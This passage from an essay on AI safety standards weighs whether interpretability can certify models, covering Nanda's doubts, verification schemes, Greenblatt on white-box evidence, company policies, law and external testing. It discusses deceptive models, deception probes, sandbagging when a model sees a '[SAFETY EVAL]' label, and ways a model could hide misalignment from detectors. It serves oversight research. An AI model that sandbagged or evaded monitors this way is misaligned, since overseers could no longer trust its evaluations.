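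The framework would help an evaluation standard meet two requirements, a fixed procedure and reproducibility. But it scores explanations and does not estimate how often a verdict about a model is wrong. Researchers could study this by scoring explanations of models with and without planted flaws, then checking whether auditors reach correct verdicts more often when their explanations score higher. Until then, developers have no evidence that a score of 0.80 on any dimension is high enough to act on.

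### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Better scores would not satisfy Neel Nanda, who replied in 2025 to Amodei's hope for a reliable MRI for AI. He had once believed that interpretability was a realistic way, and perhaps the only one, to make safeguards highly reliable, on the reasoning that a deceptive model can easily fake its answers but not its thoughts. He came to think that people who argued this way saw the flaws in behavioural testing clearly but did not hold interpretability to the same standard.

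His reasons include the errors in current tools and the lack of a ground truth to check them against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special-purpose rules that no tidy explanation covers, and a very capable model might learn to make its computations unreadable. Above all, he doubts that anyone can prove the absence of deception. A developer who understands 99 per cent of a model still has to show that there is no deception in the other 1 per cent, and nobody knows what percentage would be enough. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

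To get round the problem, a reader of Nanda's essay suggested that a developer who understands 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, which might contain a deceptive mechanism. Another reader replied that the best explanations so far covered perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny parts of models they tried to explain. The circuit in the worked example is a better explanation than that, but running it alone still loses a fifth of the model's performance on the one task it is supposed to explain.

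Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability as one layer among several, because a weak method is valuable if it catches what others miss. For example, a white-box test would help even if it detected only a quarter of the misaligned models that pass every behavioural test. He also admits that he can't predict what huge numbers of AI researchers might discover.

His argument is convincing against a standard that would certify a model as safe because a search of its internals found nothing, but much weaker against one that requires developers to run white-box tests and investigate anything suspicious.

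### Verification instead of explanation

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, object to making interpretability the condition for deployment, even if interpretability works. They focus mainly on AI in fields such as medicine, credit, employment and criminal justice. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how a surgeon's brain produces decisions, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, records of outcomes, legal liability and the power to withdraw a licence.

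They also argue that a regulator should authorise particular uses of a model, not the model in general, because ability varies greatly between similar tasks. In one experiment, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Understanding a fault also does not guarantee a remedy. In a clinical study, researchers could detect hazards in a model's internal representations 53 percentage points more often than the model's output reflected them.

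Their alternative, Verification Coverage, checks each deployment for six things:

- use that stays within an approved purpose
- a way to check the system's outputs
- monitoring after release
- a named party who is responsible
- a way for affected people to appeal
- conditions, set in advance, for withdrawing the system

Each of the six counts as 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 if not, and the deployment's score is the lowest of these values. A deployment with five of the six therefore scores 0, rather than the average of 0.83, and may not go ahead. This rule is demanding, since Konrad and colleagues find at least one serious weakness in existing arrangements in each of the five fields they rate. In medicine, for example, only 62 of 692 approved AI devices had documents that included a prospective study of performance after release.

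The comparison with surgeons fails for a model with a hidden aim. A surgeon with bad intentions can harm a limited number of patients before someone notices, and other surgeons do not share those intentions. All copies of a model share its flaws, and they could behave well under every check until it is too late to withdraw the model. Konrad and colleagues accept that looking inside a model is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, and their scheme allows for such evidence. It also includes a decision rule and a responsible party, which the two interpretability schemes lack.

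### Whether white-box evidence would persuade anyone

Even an accurate white-box result may not change a decision. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, considers a model that has done nothing visibly wrong but sets off a deception probe whenever it gets a fake opportunity to escape. Greenblatt doubts this would persuade a company to withdraw the model, even if the method had strong theoretical and experimental support. He thinks people will take drastic and expensive action only if the evidence includes behaviour they can understand.

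He sees several other uses for white-box methods. They can help investigators find an input that makes the model do something plainly terrible, although too intensive a search could make almost any model look bad. They can support one interpretation of an incident over another. Staff who believe the evidence can take precautions that require little effort, and researchers can use a good detector to test remedies. One reader questioned this last use, because a model that developers repeatedly adjust until the detector stops flagging it may learn to hide its misalignment.

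Experience since then mostly supports Greenblatt. The NLA descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answers were convincing because they led researchers to faulty training examples that anyone could read. No similar evidence confirmed the hints that Claude Mythos 5 doubted the simulation it was in.

Greenblatt also mentions an exception that matters for standards, which is that a company could commit in advance, perhaps by contract, to act on a particular white-box result. Nobody would then need persuading during a crisis, when withdrawing the model would be most expensive. But someone would still have to persuade the company to sign, and a sensible company would first ask how often the test raises false alarms.

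### What company policies require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's scaling policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, lists what the company plans to do when AI can automate or dramatically accelerate research in important fields. The list includes alignment assessments that meaningfully incorporate mechanistic interpretability, though according to a footnote, the list only summarises commitments made elsewhere. For the rest of the industry, the policy recommends evidence that models lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage, without specifying the method.

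A separate roadmap, preserved in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), contained the more detailed commitment and set a target date of 1 October 2026. The company would aim to use interpretability in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", and would test its assessments on deliberately misaligned models. Anthropic had high confidence in achieving the other parts of the goal but only moderate confidence in the interpretability part, partly because it might not finish analyzing a new model by the release date.

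This goal was the closest any of these company documents came to requiring interpretability, and it was a good test, because an interpretability finding counts for little in a release decision if behavioural tests would have produced it anyway. But Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) explains that interpretability has become an important part of alignment assessments and that all recent system cards include evidence from it. The roadmap does not say whether that evidence went beyond what behavioural methods had found. Anthropic also acknowledges that it tested its arguments on misaligned models less extensively than it had intended.

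Anthropic is now considering which alignment goals would be most effective. Its roadmap has dated goals for security, safeguards and policy, but none for alignment apart from keeping Claude's published constitution up to date. The policy describes roadmap goals as public targets rather than hard commitments, so Anthropic did not break any rule by dropping this one. OpenAI can also change its use of activation probes to monitor its agents.

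Mowshowitz criticises the arrangement in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in which the company promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. A company that badly wants to release a model can always persuade itself that its argument is good. A required interpretability test would constrain the company only if the policy also specified which result counts as a failure.

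### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act is legally binding and, according to Konrad and colleagues, regulates high-risk systems, such as those used for credit or employment decisions, through requirements that include risk management, documentation, human oversight and monitoring after release. A company can meet these requirements without explaining how the system works internally. An amendment has postponed the requirements to December 2027 and August 2028.

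Companies that provide general-purpose models have separate duties, and they can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Under the code, signatories should involve independent external evaluators for models that pose the most serious risks, with some exceptions.

Technical standards are further from requiring interpretability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, but the framework is voluntary. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. Companies can have their management processes certified under it, but this certification is not a test result for a model. Neither document specifies a white-box test or an acceptable error rate.

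### Who outside the company could run the tests

Reviewing a company's argument is easier to arrange than repeating its experiments. Anthropic's policy requires at least one full external review when a Risk Report covers models past its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They receive an almost complete version of the report, but the policy gives them no right to run the model or read its activations. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision.

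Such a review can be critical of the company. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. After seeing nonpublic material, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. A similar review could reveal that a company had given an interpretability result too much weight. It would be less likely to reveal a flaw like the one in the sandbagging game, where a probe also responded to harmless double negatives, because reviewers would need to run the probe themselves.

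Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommends that governments require developers of the most capable models to engage external evaluators. The company has also promised to embed independent evaluators, with deeper access to its models than outsiders usually have, and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support this. Evaluators may hesitate to criticise the company if they depend on it for both money and access. The European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models since August 2026. The AI Act allows it to request technical access to models, including their source code, so it could in principle run white-box tests if it had the staff.

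Outside testers would also need procedures that others can repeat. Jacob Steinhardt's organisation, Transluce, which studies AI systems independently of their developers, wants to express questions about a model as short computer programs. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) gives an example that tests for sandbagging. The program generates 20 tasks, gives each to the model with and without the label "[SAFETY EVAL]", and has a second model rate the skill of every answer from 0 to 10. It reports sandbagging if the unlabelled answers score more than 1.5 points higher on average. Other programs could read activations, replace them or train the model further. Transluce plans to train an AI system on the results of many such programs. The system would turn a question in ordinary language into a program and find cases that a person can check by running the code.

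This would give testers a fixed procedure and a threshold set in advance. Steinhardt points out that the training data can never be wrong, because the correct answer is whatever the program returns. But the program may measure the wrong thing. A model that sandbags whenever it recognises a test might recognise the unlabelled tasks too, which would make the gap between the scores close to zero. Testers could try many variations of such a program through a company's public interface, but they would need an open model or the developer's permission to run versions that read or replace activations.
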